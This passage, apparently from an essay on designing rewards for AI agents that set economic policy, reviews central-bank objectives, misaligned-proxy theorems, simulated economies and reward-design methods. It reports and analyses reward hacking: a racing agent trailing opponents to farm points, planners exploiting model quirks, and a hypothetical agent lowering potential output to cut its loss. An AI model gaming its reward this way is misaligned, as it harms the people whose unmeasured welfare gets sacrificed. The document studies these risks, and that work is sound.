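The output gap is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe potential output. Suppose output is below potential in both outcomes, and the bank underestimates potential by one percentage point. It will measure gaps of 0 in A and 1.5 in B instead of 1 and 2.5. With $\lambda$ at 1, B now appears to be better, with a loss of 3.25 against 4, so the bank makes the wrong choice even though it knows exactly what it wants.

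The US Federal Reserve does not define its objective with a numerical formula. Its *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* sets an inflation goal of 2% but no fixed goal for employment, because the maximum level of employment "is not directly measurable". When the two goals conflict, the Fed's policy committee promises a "balanced approach" but does not specify how much weight each gets.

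Even this loosely worded objective has changed. The 2020 version aimed to reduce "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, and the 2025 version dropped the word, according to a comparison of the texts by Brookings, a research institute. Written as a formula, an objective that counted only shortfalls would penalise employment below its maximum but not above it. Jerome Powell, then the bank's chairman, explained that the old wording was never a promise to ignore a tight labour market. Experts who had spent years on the objective still found that readers could misread it.

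The formula has no terms for inequality, health, the environment or financial crises. Svensson would treat financial stability as a constraint that normally has no effect on decisions, and have the bank announce when it does. This is sensible for a human committee, whose members can recognise an emerging crisis that no one defined in advance, but an agent would need somebody to write the constraint down.

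### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem that makes Hadfield-Menell's warning about incomplete objectives precise. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values, such as health or leisure. She always prefers more of each one. Every attribute uses some of the limited resources and has a lowest possible level. The designer writes a proxy that rewards only some of the attributes, and a robot optimises it as far as it can.

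If the robot's changes eventually settle at some final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy rewards. That would raise the proxy score, so the state could not be final.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. If the site starts out diverse and pleasant but unprofitable, optimisation could go like this:

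| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy total rises throughout. The true total rises at first, because the site had too little revenue and engagement, so a designer who checked partway would see a great success. The true total then falls below where it began.

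Here the damage is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the damage has no limit. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or very bad, and at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Suppose a government divides 100 units of resources between consumer goods and health care, and welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. An even split gives a welfare of 7.8. If the proxy rewards only consumer goods, health care falls to the legal minimum. Welfare is then 6.8 if that minimum is 10 units, 4.6 if it is 1 unit and 0 if it is a hundredth of a unit, and it falls without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

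An economy meets some of the theorem's assumptions. Labour, land and time are scarce. Any objective people could write today would omit something they value, since even a list of 31 indicators has acknowledged gaps. Some things people value can also fall to disastrous levels, as when a fishery collapses or a minority loses its rights.

The assumption that reducing any attribute frees resources for the others is more doubtful. Healthy people produce more, so an agent that maximised production would have a reason to keep workers healthy. Debortoli and colleagues rely on links of this kind when they use output to stand in for other parts of welfare. But an agent rewarded for production would have little reason to treat retired people, so average health might stay well above its minimum while some people got no care.

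No government optimises completely or keeps one objective forever, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing either assumption can help. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its current level, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. The designer can also keep updating the proxy to cover whichever attributes matter most relative to the resources needed to increase them. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often she updates the proxy. But she has to notice when an omitted attribute has started to matter, which is hard if she left it out because nobody could measure it.

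### Narrow tasks and weak optimisers

These exceptions suggest that a coarse objective may be good enough for a narrow task or a weak optimiser. Inflation targeting is a good test because the objective leaves out nearly everything people value, and central banks have pursued it for decades. They haven't driven health or the environment to their lowest possible levels. A central bank works mainly through one interest rate, which gives it little control over most of what the objective omits. Other parts of government look after those things, and the bank's own committee can respond to problems the objective doesn't cover.

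Results on the goals the formula does include are mixed. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), from October, describes strong growth and "quite positive" employment conditions, but also inflation that has been above the 2% goal for close to six years. The overshoot could reflect a series of shocks, mistakes about the economy or a deliberate decision to protect jobs. The committee has never published a $\lambda$, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the overshoot is regret by the committee's own standards. The case therefore shows that a coarse objective can be safe when the optimiser is weak, but not that it produces near-optimal policy.

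It also gives little reassurance about an agent with wider powers. The loss function penalises the gap between actual and potential output, so an agent can reduce the loss by raising actual output or by lowering potential output. A central bank can do little to lower potential output, and the Federal Reserve attributes changes in maximum employment largely to factors other than monetary policy. An agent that also controlled taxes, schools and benefits could discourage people from working until potential output fell to match actual output, and the loss would then be zero if inflation were on target.

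## Designing a reward without a simulator

Designers can easily foresee an agent lowering potential output to match actual output, because the loss function has only two terms. They usually find subtler tricks by running the agent and watching it. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes an agent that Sony's researchers trained to play the racing game Gran Turismo. When they rewarded only progress around the track, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect points without risking a crash by overtaking. The researchers saw this and added a reward for passing other cars. Mathewson points out that "we do not program the world", and suggests that people have managed with hand-written rewards because they also built the environments.

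### What a simulator supplies

With a simulator, a designer can do four things that she can't do with a real economy:

- run many trials quickly;
- return each trial to the same starting point, so that she can compare two rewards fairly;
- let an agent fail without hurting anyone;
- look up quantities that nobody can observe in the real world, such as how much someone would work under a different tax.

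The systems that write rewards for robots typically train 40 agents in each search. If each trial of an economic agent needed two years to show its effects, running the same search one trial at a time would take 80 years. Two years is a reasonable guess, since monetary policy can take months or years to affect the economy, as Mi, Ming and colleagues note in *Economic World Model* (2026), and a change to schools would take far longer.

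The 80 years also exclude most of the agent's training. The tax planner in *The AI Economist* trained on a billion samples, or millions of simulated tax years at 100 steps each. An agent for a real economy would have to be trained elsewhere before the first trial.

Each trial is also less informative when the designer can't reset the environment. Suppose unrelated events make growth vary by about 2 percentage points from year to year, and one reward produces half a point more growth than another. The designer would need about 128 years of data under each reward to distinguish the difference clearly from noise. Each trial would also start from the conditions the last one created, including its debts and the public's expectation of further experiments.

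### Why economic models are weak substitutes

A designer could try to build a simulator from past data, but this is difficult because people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. Estimates of how people behaved under past policies may therefore be wrong under the new one. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

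One of Lucas's examples is household spending. In a standard theory, people base their spending on permanent income, the steady income that would be worth as much as the income they expect to receive:

$$Y_p = (1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\beta^{i}\,E[Y_{t+i}]$$

Here $E[Y_{t+i}]$ is the income a household expects $i$ years from now, and $\beta$ is how much the household values money next year relative to money now. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95 and households spend 90% of their permanent income. A single payment of £1,000 raises permanent income by £50 and yearly spending by £45. But if the government pays £1,000 every year and households expect the payments to continue, yearly spending rises by £900.

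An economist who had seen only one-time payments would correctly estimate that households spend 4.5% of them in the first year. An agent that used this estimate to plan a yearly payment would get the effect wrong by a factor of 20. Real households spend more of a windfall than this simple theory implies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites figures of about 34% to 50% for unemployed households, depending on their savings. The error would then be smaller but still large.

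Lucas accepted that economists' models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this was no evidence that they could evaluate a new policy. Forecasters kept their models accurate by refitting them as behaviour drifted, which doesn't help predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (Uneasy Money, 2013) summarises his warning that policymakers can't count on an estimated relationship to persist once they adopt a policy that aims to exploit it. An agent that maximises a reward searches for such relationships, so the critique applies to it more strongly than to a cautious policymaker.

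Economists responded by building models that start from people's preferences and using them to predict how people would adapt to a new policy. This helps if the assumed preferences are right, but different assumptions can fit the same history and still lead to different predictions about a new policy.

Another response is to make only small, brief changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) discusses the argument that people may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so estimates from past data may still hold if the change is also brief. A designer could therefore use past data to predict the effects of an agent that nudges interest rates for a few quarters, but not of one that makes large or lasting changes.

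### Hayek and the calculation debate

In the socialist calculation debate of the first half of the twentieth century, economists argued about whether a central planner could allocate resources as well as a market. Friedrich Hayek objected that the planner would lack the necessary knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people, who each know things like which machine is idle this week or which customer would accept a substitute. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why the price rose.

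The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* reviews several replies. Leonid Kantorovich and others in the Soviet Union developed linear optimisation, a method for finding the best plan under many constraints. In theory, it can find an optimal allocation under the same conditions in which a market would, but a Soviet plan would have needed millions or billions of variables, far too many for the computers of the time. Companies now routinely solve problems with millions of variables, and large firms plan most of their internal affairs instead of using markets. Cockshott and Cottrell have proposed planning whole economies this way.

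Faster computers resolve the objection about calculation but not, by themselves, the one about knowledge, because someone still has to supply the algorithm with facts such as which machine is idle. Companies collect a lot of this information, but they also rely on prices from the markets around them.

The essay adds that a company's internal plans face a slow but reliable external test, because a company that plans badly enough goes bankrupt. An agent running a whole economy would face no comparable test short of a national crisis. Bankruptcy is also a very crude signal, because it reduces billions of decisions to a single yes or no. A finance minister who saw only that welfare had fallen after two years would similarly have little idea which part of the reward to change.

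Hayek's objection is weaker against an agent that only sets taxes, because people can still use their own knowledge and prices can still adjust. But the designer of that agent needs to predict how people will respond, and they may know things she doesn't. An accountant, for example, knows which earnings a client can defer until next year.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* uses simulated workers that learn how to respond to taxes, instead of relying on estimated relationships. Its main world, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid with 4 or 10 workers. They collect wood and stone, trade them in an auction, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Workers want coins and dislike labour, and each extra coin matters less the more a worker has.

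A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets, and the tax revenue is then divided equally among the workers. The planner can see incomes, possessions and trades but not skills. In one set of experiments, its objective was equality times productivity:

$$\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\mathrm{gini}\right)\times\sum_i C_i$$

$N$ is the number of workers, $C_i$ is the number of coins worker $i$ has, and the Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Suppose four workers end up with the following coins under two different tax schedules:

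| Schedule | Coins | Total | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 10, 20, 30, 140 | 200 | 0.33 | 67 |
| High tax | 30, 35, 40, 65 | 170 | 0.78 | 133 |

The high tax loses 15% of production and doubles the score.

Training workers and planner together was unstable because each kept changing the problem the other had to solve. The team first introduced the costs of labour, then random taxes, and only later let the planner optimise its objective. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve, partly because the workers had not yet learned to respond sensibly.

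The team compared the planner with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

$$T'(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e}$$

$T'(z)$ is the tax rate on an extra coin at income $z$. $G(z)$ is the weight society gives to extra money for people who earn more than $z$, and $a(z)$ describes how quickly incomes thin out above $z$. The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which people raise their income when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%.

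In a simple economy where 100 workers each made one decision, the planner's taxes closely matched the formula's. In one of the Gather-Trade-Build worlds, the planner beat the formula on equality times productivity by more than 12% with 4 workers and by 8.6% with 10. When the objective was instead the sum of workers' well-being, with more weight given to the poor, the planner beat the formula by 8% with 4 workers and by 2% with 10.

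These gains are more impressive because the team gave the formula the elasticity that worked best. A statistical estimate from the simulated tax records was 0.87, but the formula did best with a value of about 3. If $G$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 2, for example, the higher value lowers the tax rate from 31% to 12%. The team found it by trying many values in the simulator, but a government has only the statistical estimate and would not know that it was wrong.

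Much of the discrepancy came from workers' effects on each other, which the formula ignores. When the planner raised the second-highest tax rate, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income, although neither earned enough to pay that rate.

The workers also learned to lower their tax by shifting income between years. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 60. High earners in the simulation did much the same. The team didn't see this under a simplified version of the US tax schedule, in which rates only rise with income.

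The experiments show that a simulator can reveal responses that a standard formula misses, and that a planner can do well despite such responses, since its schedule still raised the most net tax revenue of those tested. But the experiments are a poor guide to tax policy in a real country. The best taxes changed considerably with the map and with which workers had access to wood, and unlike real taxpayers, the workers couldn't hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the results "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because people might respond in ways the simulation leaves out.

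The researchers wrote that their conclusions were "not meant to be applied in the real world", but their employer, Salesforce, announced "a solid indication" that AI-designed policies work better than traditional economic methods. The follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes itself as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies for policymaking.

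The team also claimed that its framework doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique, because the workers adapt to each tax. This is true of the simulated workers, but a designer who wanted to use the results would still need evidence from real behaviour that people have similar preferences and options. The experiments also don't test whether equality times productivity is a good reward, because the team used the same formula to train the planner and to score it.

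### Later simulated economies

Later work has made simulated economies larger and more realistic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes TaxAI, which has up to 10,000 households and is calibrated to US data. In a version with 1,000 households, output per person was nineteen times higher under a newer planner than under the 2022 US tax schedule. No change in tax rates could plausibly do this in the real US, so the planner probably exploited something unrealistic in the model. A designer who tested a reward in TaxAI might therefore learn more about the model's flaws than about the reward.

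Other researchers use language models to simulate people. In Karten, Li and colleagues' *LLM Economist* (2025), 100 workers each have a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. A language model sets each worker's hours, and another instance, the planner, sets the taxes. The paper's abstract reports better results than the Saez formula, but the Saez schedules did better in the experiments. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner raised simulated welfare by 93% over current US rates, and a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The tuned schedule had an advantage because the researchers found it by adjusting the planner's solution.

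Karten and colleagues fitted the workers' skills to US census data, so the simulated incomes look realistic. But a small language model generates the workers' responses to taxes, their skills never change, and they can't trade. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model as the planner and reports greater equality in a simulated economy without much loss of productivity.

Researchers have checked some larger simulations against real statistics. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, cites a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers. The simulation's creators compared its overall behaviour with census and labour data. The paper describes such simulations as a complement to existing methods, useful for suggesting and stress-testing hypotheses.

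Mi and colleagues made one of the most detailed comparisons with real data. They trained simulated US households to imitate survey responses from 2014 to 2018, linked them to a model of the wider economy, and tested the result on later years. The one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were all within 0.8% of the real figures. But US output grew by about 2.8% that year, so a simple guess of 2% growth would have been about as close on output.

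The model did not predict the fall in output in 2020. When the researchers imposed an 8% cut in working hours, it reproduced the direction of the main changes. It then produced a 5.2% recovery in output the next year, close to the actual 6.1%.

Testing a reward requires predictions about policies that nobody has tried, and here the evidence is much weaker. The team simulated a government that borrowed heavily in the early years and compared the results with those of an established model by the economist Mark Gertler:

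| Effect of early borrowing | Mi and colleagues' model | Gertler's model |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +0.7% | +0.2% |
| Total investment | −2.2% | −1.9% |
| Productive capital | no change | −1.5% |
| Output | +0.1% | −0.5% |

An agent rewarded for output would borrow early in one model and avoid it in the other. The researchers point out that such experiments have "no observed ground truth", so the comparison can't establish which model is right.

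A language model also tried out tax policies in the simulated economy before choosing one. When its objective was output, its policy led to 8.9% more simulated output by 2025 than the policy the same model chose without trying any out. When its objective was welfare, it chose higher taxes, and simulated output was 11% lower.

The extra output came with a 13% rise in hours worked, but the model predicts hours poorly. In the test data, 24% of people reported doing no work, while the model predicted about 7%. Its predictions of how individuals' hours would change were barely better than guessing the average change. In the borrowing experiments, the researchers also kept the households' decision rules fixed while the policy changed, which is what Lucas warned against. In *The AI Economist*, by contrast, workers do adapt to policy, but nobody has matched their behaviour to real data.

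A designer can reduce her dependence on any one model by testing a policy in several. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a central-bank agent trained on a model of the US economy from 1987 to mid-2007. Its interest-rate rule reduced the bank's loss by more than 35% compared with common rules. In eleven other models, inflation and output varied less under the agent's rules than under the standard ones. This is much better evidence than a good score in the original model, because testing in other models would probably expose a trick that depended on one model's quirks. But the models could share a mistake, and the agent's training data ended just before the financial crisis.

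### Theory, natural experiments and pilots

Theory lets a designer find some flaws in a reward without the expense or harm of a real trial. Simple arithmetic showed that under some driving rewards, an agent could crash too often and still score well. A simple growth model showed that an agent rewarded for total output would leave nothing to consume. A designer should do this kind of analysis first, but it can reveal only the responses that the theory's assumptions allow. The Saez formula worked when each worker made one independent decision, but did worse once workers could trade and plan across years.

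A natural experiment partly makes up for being unable to reset the economy. When the US government sent out tax rebates in 2001, the timing depended on a digit of each taxpayer's Social Security number, so economists could compare households that had received the money with similar ones still waiting for it. The waiting households show roughly what would have happened without the payment, which a designer would otherwise have to rerun the economy to find out.

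But the designer can't choose which natural experiments occur, and an optimiser makes sequences of decisions. Suppose it makes 20 quarterly choices, and past governments would have made each of them half the time. The chance that a given stretch of history contains the whole sequence is about one in a million. Records may therefore help her judge individual decisions but provide almost no evidence about the optimiser's full strategy.

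Pilot schemes provide more of what a simulator would. If a government could try 40 rewards in 40 similar regions at once, the 80-year search would take two years. A failure would harm one region instead of the whole country, and untreated regions would provide a comparison. Pilots might be good enough for a policy whose effects are mostly local, such as a job-training scheme.

For wider policies, a pilot can mislead because people may respond differently when they know it will end. In the permanent-income example, a two-year pilot that paid £1,000 a year would initially raise yearly spending by about £88, instead of the £900 expected from a permanent scheme. A small pilot also barely changes national prices, so it would miss effects like the fall in the price of wood that hurt the poorest workers in *The AI Economist*.

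An agent can also succeed in a pilot by methods that fail nationally. If its reward is regional production, it could cut business taxes and attract firms from the next region. The pilot would look like a success, but if every region did the same, the country would gain little or nothing. The government could penalize the agent for firms that move, but only if it thought of this in advance or noticed where the firms had come from. Some policies can't be piloted, such as separate central-bank interest rates for regions that share a currency.

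### Asking an AI system to predict the effects

A capable AI system might make up for the designer's poor foresight. She could describe a reward and ask the system what an agent would do with it and how people would respond. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026) tested part of this ability by giving 13 language models information about households from six US surveys and asking for predictions on 32 tasks. Some tasks concerned responses to real events, including the 2001 tax rebates and the 2008 stimulus payments.

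The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, reduced the error in numerical predictions about such responses by 13.6% compared with assuming no response. Across all numerical tasks, its improvement was 12.2%, while a conventional statistical method trained separately on each task achieved 19%. The language models did equally well on data released after their training, so their performance didn't come only from memorized answers.

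These gains look small, but individual households are hard for anyone to predict. A finance minister mostly needs totals, where random errors largely cancel out. If predictions for a million households are each wrong by about £1,000 in unrelated directions, the average will be wrong by only about £1. A shared bias doesn't cancel, so if every prediction were also £100 too high, the average would be about £100 too high. Huang and colleagues found that models systematically guessed too high on some tasks and too low on others.

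Besides predicting how households behave, the designer needs to predict which policy the agent would find, and a predictor less capable than the agent could miss it. An AI system could help by searching for loopholes in many economic models at once, which would restore some of the missing trials. It would find many mistakes faster than a human team but would have the same difficulty telling a flaw in the reward from a flaw in a model.

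The designer could first ask the system to forecast the results of pilots, then compare its forecasts with what happened. Accurate forecasts for 40 pilots would be a sound reason to trust the system on similar local policies. They would be much weaker evidence that it could forecast the effects of a national policy that changes prices and expectations everywhere, because none of the pilots would have tested forecasts of those changes.

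## What scaling requires, and reward design in smaller pieces

A designer who can't test a reward on a whole economy could divide the work into pieces small enough to check. Roboticists have tried several ways to do this, most of which make reward design easier on small problems. An economy is much larger, so it matters how well each method scales.

### Four conditions

A method of specifying rewards scales if four things remain true as the environment grows:

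1. Regret stays bounded, as a share of what the best policy could achieve.
2. The number of human judgements grows slowly, roughly in line with the number of things the designer cares about.
3. Each judgement stays within a person's competence.
4. The trials needed stay affordable.

Dropping any one of these conditions would let a useless method qualify. If regret didn't matter, the designer could give every state a reward of zero, which takes no judgements and no trials. If the number of judgements didn't matter, she could ask people to compare every possible outcome, even though just 31 indicators, each either good or bad, have more than two billion combinations. If competence didn't matter, she could show someone a thousand draft rewards and ask which is best. And if the number of trials didn't matter, she could search by brute force, as Singh and colleagues did for the hungry creature.

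### One environment at a time

Engineers usually adjust a single reward until it works in every practice environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program works out what they have in common:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde{\theta}_1, \ldots, \tilde{\theta}_N) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{\theta}_i \mid \theta, \tilde{M}_i)$$

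Here $\theta$ is the true weights and $\tilde{\theta}_i$ is the weights the designer wrote for environment $\tilde{M}_i$. Each factor in the product is the designer model from IRD, applied to one environment. Suppose a household robot's behaviour in one room shows that avoiding a vase is worth at least two extra steps, and its behaviour in another shows that keeping clear of a person is worth at least five. The program then favours weights that satisfy both, although the designer never had to weigh avoiding the vase against keeping clear of the person.

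The researchers tested this with people recruited online. Thirty of them used sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds with different terrains. Another 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried both methods. Across the two tasks, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Some of the reduction in regret could have come from the inference alone, but separate rewards still had lower regret when the researchers applied the inference to the single rewards too.

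In follow-up experiments on the grid worlds, the advantage of designing separate rewards was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. When every environment contained all five, separate rewards did about as well as a single one, because the designer had to balance all the terrains at once. The method saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. The designer's work grows with the number of environments, which is acceptable only if a modest number of them can cover all the important trade-offs.

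Participants also had a lot of help. The researchers showed them the path the true reward would produce and asked them to match it, so they didn't need to know what they wanted or recognise a bad result unaided. In the robot arm task, they could also see the path each slider setting produced. A finance minister has no ideal path to copy and no planner to show her what a draft reward would do.

Language models can also divide up a task. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that splits a robot's task into parts, writes a reward and revises it based on the robot's behavior. Robots trained with its rewards succeeded at least as often as those trained with rewards written by people or by Eureka. But each candidate reward still needed a full round of training. The two best methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* split tasks in the same way, but they also made several other changes,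 so their success doesn't show how much the splitting helped.

### Choosing the questions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* breaks the choice of reward, rather than the environment, into smaller pieces. A program shows the designer a few candidate rewards, she picks the one that produces the behaviour she likes best, and the program uses her answer to choose the next set.

In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy her flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Suppose these flights are available:

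| Price | Stops | Overnight | Full cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | $14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | $10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | $13 |

Alice first writes a reward that counts only the price, and the program picks the $6 flight. She adds a penalty of $5 per stop. The program then picks the $7 flight, and she is satisfied. Because this best flight happens to be overnight, she forgets to include a penalty for overnight flights. Later the program has to choose between two direct flights, a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight. It buys the overnight flight, which costs her the equivalent of $9.

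IRD can't fill this gap. If the stop penalty is right, the $7 flight is best for any overnight penalty below $6, so her reward shows only that the penalty is less than $6. The program therefore offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. Under the first, which counts only the price, the $6 flight is best. The second also deducts $3 for flying overnight, which makes the $8 flight best. She wouldn't buy either flight, but she prefers the $8 one. Both have one stop, so her answer shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference in price. The penalty must then lie between $2 and $6, and any value in that range leads to the right choice between the two direct flights.

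The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid r^*)\right]$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the program's uncertainty about her answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain given her true reward, $r^*$. A choice between two nearly identical flights is a bad question, because she would answer almost at random whatever her tastes were. A choice between two rewards gives at most one bit, so identifying her true reward among a million takes at least 20 such answers. Doubling the number of possible rewards raises that minimum by only one, which helps a lot with the second condition.

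The researchers tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on navigation in a ten-by-ten grid. In one experiment, small questions, though chosen at random, led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five answers. Full IRD had the designer choose from all 10,000 candidate rewards at once. It did better at first, but her choices kept showing what was best in the design environment and revealed little about how she ranked the alternatives. In another experiment, questions chosen for information gain did better than random ones.

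But no person answered these questions. The researchers simulated the answers using the same designer model and value of $\beta$ that the program used to interpret them. The experiments therefore show that the inference works if people behave as the model assumes, but they don't test whether people do. Wrong assumptions can also make the program confident in a bad answer. When the true reward included interactions between features and the program assumed a simple weighted sum, it became confident but still had high regret.

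The method also relies on cheap trials. The program worked out in advance how an agent would behave under each of 100 candidate rewards.

### Choosing the environments

Asking Alice about flights can't reveal what she thinks of a feature that none of them has. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* deals with this by choosing new environments. Its program keeps a collection of rewards that fit what the designer has written so far. For each possible environment, it estimates how much the designer's next reward would narrow the collection, and it proposes the environment with the highest estimate.

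These tend to be environments where the remaining candidate reward functions lead to different behavior. For example, if nothing disturbs the economy, a central bank that gives output a weight of 1 behaves the same as one that gives it 0.25, since both keep inflation on target and output at its potential. After energy prices rise, the two banks choose different combinations of inflation and lost output. A program that had not yet determined the weight would therefore generate a question about the energy shock.

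Fourteen robotics experts used the method to design rewards for a simulated car over four rounds. Their rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed for random environments or crowded roads. Earlier rewards had often handled crowded roads already, even though these seem like a harder test. The program found less obvious failures, including a crash on a fairly empty road and near misses that broke none of the researchers' seven rules.

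This takes a lot of computation, because before each proposal the program has to plan the car's behaviour for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that is 100,000 planning problems. The program also needs a supply of realistic environments, which the researchers describe as an open problem. An economist could list past shocks, but the most informative shock might be one that hasn't happened.

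Recent successors need fewer human judgements but still have to plan. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses an environment and two contrasting behaviours together, then asks a person which behaviour is better. In a study with 25 people, the rewards inferred from six comparisons per task had a median correlation with the intended rewards of 0.97 for a robot carrying coffee over a table and 0.78 for a delivery robot. The better of two alternative methods reached 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task wasn't statistically significant. Participants also found *CRED*'s comparisons easier. The study is better evidence of people's competence than simulated answers are, but the researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. The program also had to plan or train a policy for every reward it considered.

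In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have an expert demonstrate good behaviour instead of writing or comparing rewards. They prove that, after a warm-up period, the error depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the demonstrations can reveal, not on how many environments are available. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose mazes with no reachable goal, where the expert wanders at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same.

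That is encouraging about the number of judgements needed. But Villin and colleagues also identify an error that more demonstrations can't remove. If a new environment depends on an aspect of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, the program can't infer that aspect. Their tests also had at most 49 states, and the theory assumes an expert who behaves almost optimally, whereas nobody can demonstrate near-optimal management of an economy.

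### What people have already arranged

A designer might be able to learn some of what she has left out without answering any questions. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn the idea behind the robot waiter, that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves, into an algorithm. It looks for the reward $\theta$ that makes the observed state $s_0$ most likely, adding up every history that could have led there:

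$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

Suppose a vase stands in the middle of a room, and someone who didn't care about it would break it half the times they crossed the room. The vase would then have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten crossings. If it is still intact after ten, that is strong evidence that the person took care to avoid it. A clean carpet isn't evidence that anyone avoided it, because walking on it leaves no trace.

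In small grid worlds, the algorithm learned to protect vases and to pick apples after seeing apples in a basket. In another test, the robot saw that one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was still running, and inferred that it should use the remaining battery to keep the train going. Two methods that penalised changes to the world failed this test because they also penalised using the battery.

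The algorithm also misses preferences that people didn't need to act on. If a vase stands far from anywhere the person needed to walk, it would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot doesn't learn whether the vase matters and may break it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want very much but didn't put there.

Some parts of an economy are deliberate and costly to maintain, such as food inspections, deposit insurance and pensions, and it is reasonable to infer that somebody values them. But nobody chose the overall level of rents or the length of the average commute, and some outcomes are the opposite of what people want. Suppose ten people fish in a lake, and an extra boat earns its owner 10 points but depletes the stock, which takes 3 points from each of the ten, including the owner. Each owner gains 7 points by adding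 a boat, whatever the others do, but if all ten add one, each ends up 20 points worse off. An algorithm that treated the depleted lake as one person's choice would infer that people wanted it depleted.

Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a world shaped by several people with different goals, which would help here. But the algorithm would still need a model of how the economy works. To infer anything from the current level of inequality, it would have to estimate how much inequality other policies would have produced and what those policies would have cost. That requires the same kind of model a simulator uses, applied to the past.

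An existing economy may be more useful as a checklist. Shah and colleagues propose that a robot could tell Alice where her stated reward conflicts with the inferred one, then ask what she wants. Similarly, a minister could look for things that her country spends money to protect but her draft reward ignores. This would catch some omissions before any trial, but it would miss anything that has never needed protection.

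### Asking about outcomes instead of behaviour

All these methods need a planner, a simulator or a model of the past. The designer can avoid this by comparing outcomes directly, without working out which reward would produce them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this in two stages. First, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of measurable quantities and a plausible range for each. The method then generates hypothetical outcomes within those ranges and asks which of two is better. For a pandemic, it might ask whether a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases is better than looser rules with more. Each pair differs in at most two quantities, to make the comparison easier.

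The researchers tested this on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. Learning the weights took 1,000 comparisons with noise-free answers and 2,000 with noisy ones. At one a minute, 1,000 comparisons would take about 17 hours, which a government could easily spare. The program needed no more comparisons than other methods did, although it used imagined outcomes and they used real ones.

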